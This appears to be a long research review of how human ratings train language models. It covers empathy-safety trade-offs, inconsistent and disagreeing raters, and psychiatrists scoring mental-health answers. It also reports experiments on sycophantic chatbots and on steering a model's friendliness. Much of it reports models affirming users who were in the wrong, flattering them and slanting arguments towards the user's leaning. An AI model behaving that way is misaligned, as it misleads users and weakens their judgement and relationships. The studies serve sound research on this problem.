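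The wedding question is also not quite like a factual question. The team found early evidence that warm models are more likely to affirm users when they shouldn't in personal advice, which would mean more answers like A. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a small effect in the same direction in their experiment with AI judges.

### Supportive against safe

Empathy was the top priority for 62.7% of the 335 people surveyed by Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*. All had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years; 124 were university students and 211 were recruited online. Active listening came second. The list also included trust and rapport, respect for the patient's autonomy, and support for changes that patients want to make themselves.

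The ranking makes empathy look more dominant than it was. When respondents rated each quality out of 5, the averages ranged only from 4.16 to 4.35. Someone who puts empathy first may care almost as much about keeping control of their own decisions.

Beikzadeh and colleagues used the survey to write profiles of 150 respondents, then had GPT-5 role-play them. Playing 100 of these respondents, GPT-5 ranked five possible answers to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums on Reddit. The researchers trained a reward model for each of the five qualities and a sixth for safety, which they added because they considered it essential in mental health care. They used several methods to train versions of a small chat model, Mistral-7B. GPT-5 then compared the versions' answers to 600 new posts while playing the other 50 respondents.

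| Training method | Empathy: comparisons won | Safety: comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy preferences alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy preferences, adjusted by the safety reward model | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Empathy and safety preferences in one formula | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Two separately trained models, merged afterwards | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Imitation of the most empathetic answers | 20.9% | 44.8% |

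In the second row, the model learns a weaker preference for an empathetic answer if the safety model scores that answer lower than the alternative. This method gave safety and empathy equal weight, which would not settle the wedding case. The invented scores for safety and supportiveness there add up to 7 for every answer, so only helpfulness separates B from the other two.

The 47.8% figure is how often GPT-5 judged the model's answer safer than a rival's, averaged over six rivals. It depends on which rivals were used, and it does not mean that half of the answers were unsafe. Training on empathy alone left the model safer than the original Mistral-7B, but joint training improved safety further.

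Merging two separate models did worse on both qualities than either form of joint training, so that loss clearly came from the method. By contrast, the first two rows show joint training gaining about 15 points in safety and losing 16 in empathy. No method in the study scored highest on both.

Training for more qualities at once weakened the benefit for safety. A model trained on all six qualities won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference, compared with 56.9% for one trained on safety and general principles of good conversation. But its safety advantage over the original model was small (52.3% to 46.8%) and not statistically significant. The researchers think the optimization pressure was spread over too many qualities.

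GPT-5 playing a patient is also a weak substitute for the patient. As a check, six clinicians compared the six-quality model with the original on 100 posts, and the majority favored the trained model more often than the original on every quality, including safety. But the clinicians agreed with each other little more than chance on which answer was better overall. On the posts where they had a majority preference, GPT-5 chose the trained model every time, so its choices gave no indication of when the original was better. No patient used any of these models, and nobody measured symptoms.

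### What better training can't remove

Part of the conflict between helpfulness and safety depends on how researchers define helpfulness. Dai and colleagues define it without regard to content, so a safe answer to a dangerous request must count as unhelpful. Yuan and colleagues give credit for a good alternative, which reduces the conflict before any training starts. Human reviewers preferred safe completions, which suggests that the improvement was more than a change of definition, but the reviewers weren't the people who had made the requests.

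Other conflicts arise because the model doesn't know who is asking. A licensed fireworks technician and someone building a bomb can send the same question about ignition circuits, and one answer has to serve both. GPT-5 withheld the numbers and suggested the manufacturer's data sheet and a certified firing system. This is a reasonable compromise, but it takes the technician some extra time.

The wedding question has a milder version of this problem, because whether Answer A is fair depends on what the sister said about the trip. Asking the user would resolve much of the conflict, but raters in HH-RLHF tended to give lower ratings to answers that asked clarifying questions.

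A user can also ask for something that no honest answer can provide. If missing the wedding was a mistake, a model can't truthfully say it was right, however well trained the model is. It can still be kind about how hard the choice was.

Even with the best available method, someone still has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another. In the therapy study, the researchers chose to weight empathy and safety equally. Safety wasn't among the qualities the survey asked people to rank, so the 335 respondents couldn't say how much empathy they would give up for it.

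## How consistent raters are, and whether experts do better

Training on empathy or safety ratings assumes that the ratings measure something stable. Survey researchers have known for decades that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite 1964 work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers when he asked them the same political question months apart.

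### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four kinds. The examples are from PRISM, where some people gave the same kind of exchange a score out of 100 more than once.

| Kind of response | What the rater does | How to detect it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | Gives a score because the task requires one | Scores for the same item swing widely over time, with nothing in the item to explain it | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" |
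| Opinion built on the spot | Judges by whatever consideration comes to mind | Scores change with the wording when the substance is the same | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Artefact of the question or task | Misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | Scores depend on the order of presentation, or an obvious failure scores well | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message |
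| Stable preference | Applies a view they already hold | Scores hold up over time and across wordings, and fit the rater's related views | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement, which the researchers read as a real but unsettled view |

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as no real opinion, 14 as opinions built on the spot, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a real preference. These cases provide little evidence about personal advice, since 18 were greetings, thanks and the like, and another 8 were factual questions. The researchers also classed a case as "no real opinion" largely when they couldn't think of a reason to prefer one score over another, so inconsistent scores for greetings were almost certain to be classed that way. Because they classified only inconsistent scores, they can't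 tell how common each kind is among ratings in general.

Researchers tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to raise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

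Some of this inconsistency averages out. When raters scored two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of them gave the two scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3). The averages for the reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7, and more raters wouldn't close that gap. Either the wording misled people, or they saw a real difference that the researchers didn't, such as the mention of ignored alarms.

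Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points. But 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The flipped verdicts come from simulations with only five raters per prompt. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half.

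The researchers judged consistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much random selections of that person's scores varied. They did not measure whether someone changed their mind about a prompt. A rater who gives 20 to a question about avoiding self-harm and 95 to a request for methods may therefore look less consistent than one who gives 90 to both. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were also stricter. The result is good evidence that the choice of raters affects the labels, but it doesn't show that the strict raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

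Dropping inconsistent raters also doesn't help when raters read the question differently. Raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, supportive or actionable may each give the same scores every time. In the wedding case, they might pick B, A and C respectively while disagreeing only about what the word means. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers who mistake this for a difference in values may try to personalize the model when they should fix the question. They suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, or testing whether particular items work differently for different groups of raters.

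### When people choose again

Stability is simpler to test when people judge exactly the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

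People with real but moderate leanings would produce roughly this result. If someone has an 80% chance of picking the answer they usually favour, two independent choices will match $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of the time. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error is at least 11 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The researchers still excluded slight preferences when they tested their reward model.

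People who match their own earlier choice only 68% of the time are unlikely to match another person's much more often. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), three lay raters chose the more helpful answer in each of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Their agreement was 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If raters choose each of the two options about equally often, two raters with this alpha agree about 62% of the time. Much of the disagreement between lay raters may therefore come from raters' own inconsistency, though the two studies used different people and different answers.

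### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Experts might do better because they have similar training and know what to look for. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists. After a 90-minute session of practice and discussion, each rated 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which. They used a detailed rubric to score eight qualities from 1 to 5.

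The researchers measured inter-rater reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation due to some raters being stricter than others. The residual covers everything else, including disagreements about particular answers and each rater's own inconsistency. An ICC of 1 means the scores depend only on the answer, and by a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor.

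The highest value was 0.295, for active listening. The value was 0.204 for empathy, 0.161 for likelihood of harm, and 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers, so less than a tenth of the variation in the boundaries scores came from differences between the answers.

Ratings with a low ICC can still be useful for training. If one psychiatrist scores every answer a point lower than another does, the ICC falls, but the two would still pick the same winner in a preference comparison. The ICC also falls when the answers are similar in quality, because there is less variation between them to detect.

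The disagreement over boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI, was more serious. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2 because very few of them explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, and gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Preference comparisons wouldn't resolve this, since the first psychiatrist saw no difference on boundaries between most pairs.

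In interviews afterwards, the three psychiatrists described different approaches to rating. The most generous, whose scores averaged 4.19, first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and didn't penalize it for missed opportunities. Another, who averaged 3.76, also counted an answer as a failure if it was so cold that the user would close the chat and not try again. The strictest, who averaged 3.64, wanted answers to take account of the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the average of the three psychiatrists' scores doesn't reflect the clinical judgement of any of them.

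The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where their scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points, and least on ADHD, at 0.46. Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement over suicide to different tolerance for risk and different views on how directive a model should be. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

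The case that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle is strongest for boundaries, where one of them applied the same standard hundreds of times, and weaker for the other qualities. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't separate disagreement between psychiatrists from inconsistency in each one's ratings, and people can often find good reasons afterwards for scores they have already given. The harm scores are also hard to interpret, because Jafari and colleagues take the strictest psychiatrist's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 to mean that this person saw more harm than the others, but they also describe 5 as the best score on every quality.

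More raters would make the average more reliable. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a panel of eight similar psychiatrists would raise the ICC for active listening above 0.75, the guideline's threshold for excellent. Reaching that level for boundaries would take 32 psychiatrists. But even a precise average may be a poor target for training if it combines incompatible standards. Jafari says in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) that developers would be steering the model towards "no one's ideal at all".

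The researchers also polled over 100 psychiatrists at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting. According to Stanford HAI, they split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The poll suggests that the disagreement isn't limited to three people, but its cause is unclear because the article doesn't include the questions or the figures.

### Why other clinicians agreed more

Clinicians seem to agree much more often in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to messages about serious mental health situations. OpenAI reports that they agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, and calls this level of agreement "fair".

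These percentages include agreement by chance. If half of the answers were undesirable, two people guessing would agree 50% of the time, and OpenAI's range would equal 0.42 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If raters called a fifth of the answers undesirable, they would agree by chance 68% of the time, and the same range would equal 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI's post gives the drop in the share of undesirable answers between models, but not the share itself.

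*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a validation study of VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. A language model played the user in 90 conversations, and three clinicians from a group of six rated each one. The clinicians' agreement was high for this kind of judgement, with an alpha of 0.77.

| | Jafari and colleagues | OpenAI | Bentley and colleagues |
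|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single answers | Over 1,800 answers | 90 simulated conversations |
| Judgement | Score from 1 to 5 on eight qualities | Desirable or undesirable | One of four categories on five aspects of safety |
| Raw agreement between two raters | Not reported as a single figure | 71–77% | About 83% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 overall | Not reported | 0.77 |

The rating form probably explains much of the difference. Many of VERA-MH's 30 items are about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts or gave a 24-hour crisis line. Two clinicians can check these without agreeing on what good care is. The rubric also specifies how to rate boundaries, which the psychiatrists disagreed about. If a chatbot never mentions that it is an AI, the rating is "suboptimal but low potential for harm", however serious the clinician considers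 the omission.

The clinicians also had more in common, as all six worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that employs the study's authors. They trained on the form beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. This is a sensible way to get consistent ratings, but it makes the result a poor guide to how often clinicians from different backgrounds would agree.

Even so, the three clinicians were unanimous on only about three quarters of the ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm" (63 of 229 disagreements). The scoring rule may contribute to this, because the worst fault determines the whole rating. If one clinician notices a missing crisis line and another doesn't, their ratings can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

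High agreement means that raters apply a rule the same way, but the rule may still be wrong. If a rubric required every answer to mention a hotline, raters would agree almost perfectly on which answers did, even if the hotline didn't help anyone.

### Lay people and therapists

Experts could still be worth the cost if they noticed problems that lay people miss. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, compared ratings from 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists. The researchers took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where therapists answer mental health questions, and paired one therapist's answer to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Each participant rated both answers to three of the questions, and the researchers didn't mention AI until afterwards.

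The public rated the models' answers higher on every measure, including whether they were encouraging and supportive. The therapists mostly did too, and they also rated the models' answers more professionally acceptable. The therapists' results are less certain because so few therapists took part, and only 3 of their 18 comparisons passed the study's strictest significance test.

Yet about three quarters of the public said they would rather seek help from a human therapist than from a model, while around 16% had no preference and 9% moderately preferred a model. The therapists answered a different question, which was whether they would recommend a model to patients. Roughly a quarter would do so for general information. For the kind of advice people get in therapy, 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one, and one therapist (4%) was somewhat likely to.

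These answers are consistent with the ratings, because someone can like a particular reply and still want help from a person who knows them and is accountable for the advice. More than 40% of the public also said they were likely to use a model for their own mental health questions, so many of those who preferred a therapist were open to using both.

The comparison may be unfair to therapists, whose short answers on a public forum may differ from what they would tell their own patients. The models' answers were also much longer. Wang and colleagues note that a poorly rated answer could have more therapeutic value. But raters' professional training didn't reverse the public's preference. If models earn high ratings for sounding supportive, hiring therapists as raters may not change that.

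### Telling a difference in values from noise

Disagreement between raters can reflect real differences of opinion as well as noise. Suppose ten people compare the affirming Answer A with the questioning Answer B and split evenly. Five may believe that someone who has made a painful choice needs comfort, and five that a friend should mention the sister. Or all ten may have chosen more or less at random. A reward model would learn a score gap of zero in both cases, but a developer should respond differently. In the first case, it might make sense to give different users different answers, while in the second there is no preference to learn.

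Asking raters the same questions again would help to show whether they disagree because their values differ or because they are guessing. Raters with settled values should mostly repeat their choices, while raters who are guessing will often contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project.

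If the disagreement comes from different clinical schools, it should also be predictable. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they rate. Two psychiatrists who put safety first should agree with each other more than with a colleague who puts engagement first, including on answers that none of them has seen. If they don't, their stated philosophies probably don't drive their scores.

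Splitting a vague question into specific ones can show whether raters disagree about facts or about values. The psychiatrists would probably agree on whether an answer says it comes from an AI, but they might still disagree on how much that matters, however clearly the question is worded.

To track how raters read, De Langis and colleagues blurred the text and recorded which words the raters uncovered with the mouse. Raters who went back and forth between the two answers, possibly because they were unsure, disagreed with others more often. Many raters also skipped the ends of answers, especially the end of the one they rejected. Unusually fast reading could point to carelessness, but reading speed alone can't identify a bad rating. Raters who disagreed with others averaged 338 milliseconds per word, only slightly slower than the 315 for those who agreed.

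When the disagreement reflects values, Jafari and colleagues propose keeping the ratings separate, labelling them by approach, and sending the most disputed cases for human review. A service for people in crisis could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits that setting. This is harder for a general chatbot because it is often unclear whether the user is in crisis. Frequent disclaimers might stop some users from relying on the chatbot too much, but they might also put off people who have nowhere else to go.

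Repeating the ratings can't show which approach leaves people better off. One of the psychiatrists gave the example of an answer that tells someone they are doing fine, which might feel supportive at the time but delay treatment for years.

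## Single-session experiments: answers people rate highly and what they do next

Researchers can test how a supportive answer affects people by assigning different answers at random, asking for a rating, and then measuring what each person thinks and means to do. In the best-known work of this kind, Myra Cheng of Stanford University, who also led the ELEPHANT study, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Their 2025 preprint of the same title covers two of the experiments and describes the methods in more detail.

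### How often models take the user's side

The researchers first measured how often 11 models approve of something a user has done or plans to do. GPT-4o sorted answers into four groups: those that explicitly endorse the action, those that explicitly don't, those that endorse it only by implication, and neutral ones. Human annotators often disagreed about the last two groups, so the main measure leaves them out:

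$$\text{action endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{endorsing}}{\text{endorsing} + \text{not endorsing}}$$

| Prompts | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole whose writers the forum judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions | Not measured | 47% |

The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. According to Stanford University (2026), this figure averages the percentage-point gaps for general requests and Reddit posts. On general requests alone, models affirm users more than twice as often as people do.

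Most answers took no explicit side, and the rate excludes them. For GPT-4o, this removed 79% of answers to general requests. When all these answers are counted, GPT-4o approved in 19% and disapproved in 2%, while people approved in 12% and disapproved in 19%. GPT-4o therefore differed from people more by disapproving less than by approving more. Two models, Qwen and Mistral-7B, explicitly approved about as rarely as people did. The 47% for harmful actions also excludes answers that took no explicit side. GPT-5's rate there was 57%, but it took a side so seldom that it endorsed only about 4% of all the statements.

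The human answers came from professional columnists and from the most upvoted replies on Reddit, where readers tend to reward criticism, so a friend might be gentler. People score zero on the second set because the researchers picked only posts whose top comment found the writer at fault. A model answering at random would score 50%, so we can't call the 51% a bias towards the user without knowing how the models judged posts where the forum sided with the writer. Cheng and colleagues report that the result holds when crowdworkers' judgements replace Reddit's.

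These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also tend to side with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models a set of messages about decisions, mostly economic ones, in which the user said which way they were leaning. The models included some behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the choice the user was leaning towards than against it, and this imbalance has shown no clear trend since 2024.

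### Being told you were right or wrong

In the first two of Cheng's experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmItheAsshole. In one dispute, a man tells his parents that his wife is pregnant while visiting his brother, whose wife miscarried three weeks earlier. In all four, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Some participants read GPT-4o's reply, and others read a version that made the forum's argument.

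In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers accepted only people who had been through something very similar to one of four situations, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. They told GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for one group, and as the opposite for the other. They told both bots to stay polite and empathetic, and not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it.

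The table shows how much higher or lower people's scores were after the sycophantic answer than after the critical one. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and all the others from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair is the average of answers to three questions, about apologizing, doing something to make things better, and changing oneself.

| Effect of the sycophantic answer, in points | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
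|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic bot felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and rated the answers about 9% higher. In the first imagined-dispute experiment, the corresponding figures were 62%, 28% and 9%. People were probably harder to sway about their own lives because they knew much more about the conflict than the bot did. The live-chat percentages imply an average willingness to repair of about 4.4 out of 7 with the sycophantic bot and 4.9 with the critical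 one. Many people who were told they were right therefore still leaned towards making amends.

The first experiment also compared a neutral tone with that of a close friend. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things, but it may have affected the quality ratings. In the preprint's estimates, people rated the sycophantic answer 0.64 points higher on quality in the neutral tone but only 0.22 points higher in the friendly one. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, an answer that disagrees warmly, like Answer B, would lose little in the ratings.

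In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the answers, but they were labelled as written by a person for some people and by an AI for others. People rated the quality of the same text 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written it, but they were no more swayed by it.

The closest thing to an action in these studies is a message that participants wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute. About 75% apologized or admitted fault after the critical answer and 50% after the sycophantic one. They had been asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which made an admission more likely from anyone who had just been told they were wrong.

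In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment, the sycophantic bot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, and the critical bot did so much more often. Rarely raising that point of view may be how sycophancy reduces the wish to make amends, but the experiment didn't vary this separately.

The critical bot also gave poor advice, because it treated every user's behaviour as unjustified, whatever they had done. In the wedding case, that would be much harsher than Answer B. The experiments didn't include a group that got a balanced answer or a group that got no answer, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from approval and how much from blame. Cheng and colleagues say a neutral condition is hard to build because people often took neutral answers as mild approval.

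### Political opinions

Another set of experiments did include a control group. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint, Rathje, Ye and colleagues had 3,285 people chat briefly with bots about four political topics. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. The bot affirmed one group's views on gun control, questioned another group's views, and had no special instructions for a third group. The control group talked to it about cats and dogs.

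People's views became more extreme and more certain after a chat with a sycophantic bot, and less so after a chat with a disagreeable one. People preferred the sycophantic bots, chose to talk to them, and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. After talking to a sycophantic bot, they were more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Conlon and Schwardmann note that bots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes, so the result applies to bots deliberately made agreeable.

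The third experiment tested facts and validation separately. Some bots gave facts that supported or challenged the user's view, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while users' enjoyment came from validation. If this holds more widely, a developer who removes the validation but keeps the one-sided facts would get lower user ratings without reducing the bot's effect on users' opinions.

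### When people mark flattery down

Conlon and Schwardmann found that making a chatbot more sycophantic slightly lowered ratings. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, most with real money at stake. The decisions included how much to save, how much to give to a stranger and how large someone's tax bill would be. People first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or chatted for a few minutes beforehand, with an ordinary bot or one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

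| | No chat | Ordinary bot | More sycophantic bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | n/a | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the choices of people leaning opposite ways (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary bot favoured the user's side, yet it brought opposite-leaning people about a fifth closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the bot to drive people apart. The convergence probably happened because even a slanted answer contains useful information. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary bot made people somewhat more accurate. The more sycophantic bot produced almost none of this convergence, but it didn't push people further apart than no chat did.

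People rated the more sycophantic bot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though the last difference could easily be chance. These effects are tiny, and smaller than people's preference for GPT-5.2 over the older GPT-4o, which was 0.18 points for usefulness. These results give no evidence that users reward ever more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite a 2026 study by Sun and Wang in which agreement increased trust when it came without flattery.

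These results can fit with Cheng's. People may prefer approval to blame, and also prefer an ordinary, somewhat agreeable bot to a more flattering one. None of Conlon and Schwardmann's bots told people that they had behaved badly. The decisions also differed, and someone who has hurt a sister has more reason to want approval than someone estimating a tax bill.

Other studies of problems with right answers are less reassuring about sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that novices corrected more of their wrong beliefs when they used a less sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs.

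People can also trust a bot less and still be influenced by it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to the sycophantic bot from the live-chat experiment about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the bot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For one group, the banner added that this could harm relationships and well-being. Both warnings lowered trust and the wish to use the bot again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but neither had a statistically significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

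The title slightly overstates the results. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a warning as ineffective only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. For participants' feeling of being in the right, they can't rule out a benefit of up to about 0.2, so neither sycophancy warning can be called ineffective by that standard. But even a benefit of 0.2 would undo only about a third of the roughly 0.6 standard deviation difference between the sycophantic and critical bots in Cheng's live chats. A lower rating is therefore weak evidence that a flattering answer has lost its influence.

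### From these ratings to a training signal

A developer choosing between Cheng's two live-chat bots by average quality, trust or willingness to return would pick the one whose users were surer of themselves and less willing to apologize. Participants were randomly assigned to the bots, so the bot's stance caused both the higher ratings and the change in judgement. But these are group averages, so the people who liked the answers most weren't necessarily the ones who changed their minds most.

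It is harder to say that the sycophantic bot left people with worse judgement, because some participants who felt more in the right may well have been right. In one of the imagined disputes, a mother defends her 16-year-old, who had refused to make dinner when her aunt was running late. The forum blamed the mother, but plenty of sensible people would side with her. No one had judged the real conflicts, and the researchers had chosen situations in which either side could have a point.

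Even without knowing who was at fault, we can see a problem. Both bots' verdicts were fixed before they received the story, so their approval or blame carried no information about it. The two groups should have had much the same mix of good and bad behaviour, yet they ended up a full point apart on how right they felt, so at least one group's average must be inaccurate. People in both groups still rated their bot fairly well, with implied average quality ratings of about 5.6 out of 7 for the sycophantic bot and 5.1 for the critical one.

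Nobody checked whether participants later apologized. Intentions reported minutes after a chat often fade, and some of these conflicts may have been over for years. A small drop in willingness to apologize could still matter for someone who was undecided, or it could disappear by the next morning. A single-session experiment also can't detect effects that build up with repeated use.

Participants in the live chats were most like users who give a thumbs-up, because they rated an answer about their own behaviour. Those in the imagined disputes were closer to paid raters, who often have to play the part of a user, and they favoured the sycophantic answer at least as strongly. But each person saw only one answer. The live-chat ratings roughly imply that a random person from the sycophantic group would rate their answer higher than a random person from the critical group would about 59% of the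 time. That would be a substantial bias if it carried over to preference comparisons, but it may not, because a rater who sees both answers side by side can notice that one leaves out the sister. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who used both of that study's bots in turn without knowing how they differed, slightly preferred the less sycophantic one.

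## Trials over weeks: immediate appeal and later well-being

Single-session experiments end within minutes of the conversation. Longer randomised trials can collect ratings during use and measure the same people's well-being weeks later. If ratings track user welfare, people should end up better off with the models they rate more highly.

### Friendliness in five doses

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of these trials, run at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers varied how much a model acted like a friend. Relationship-seeking models joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, while relationship-avoiding models were formal and impersonal.

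The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. They made about 16,000 AI-written examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking answer with a relationship-avoiding one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of answer more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. As the model, Llama 3.1 70B, processes a conversation, its internal state at one layer changes from $h$ to:

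$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Telling the model to be friendly would have been simpler, but a user can undo an instruction by asking the model to "act more like a tool". In the team's tests, such requests hardly changed a strongly steered model.

The team randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to the five doses, about 400 to each. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal topics, such as health and relationships, and half discussed UK policy. After each conversation, they rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

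In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models (doses above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (doses below 0). By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the relationship-avoiding models more engaging over time.

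| Measure | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging, average over the month | +7.4 points |
| Likeable, average over the month | +5.4 points |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling that the AI understands them | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 points |
| Wanting to consult the AI between sessions, or acting on its advice | +2.7 points |
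| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The emotional health measure combines standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being, while the social health measure covers loneliness and contact with other people. The 95% interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a sizeable average effect in either direction is unlikely. Friendly models lifted people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

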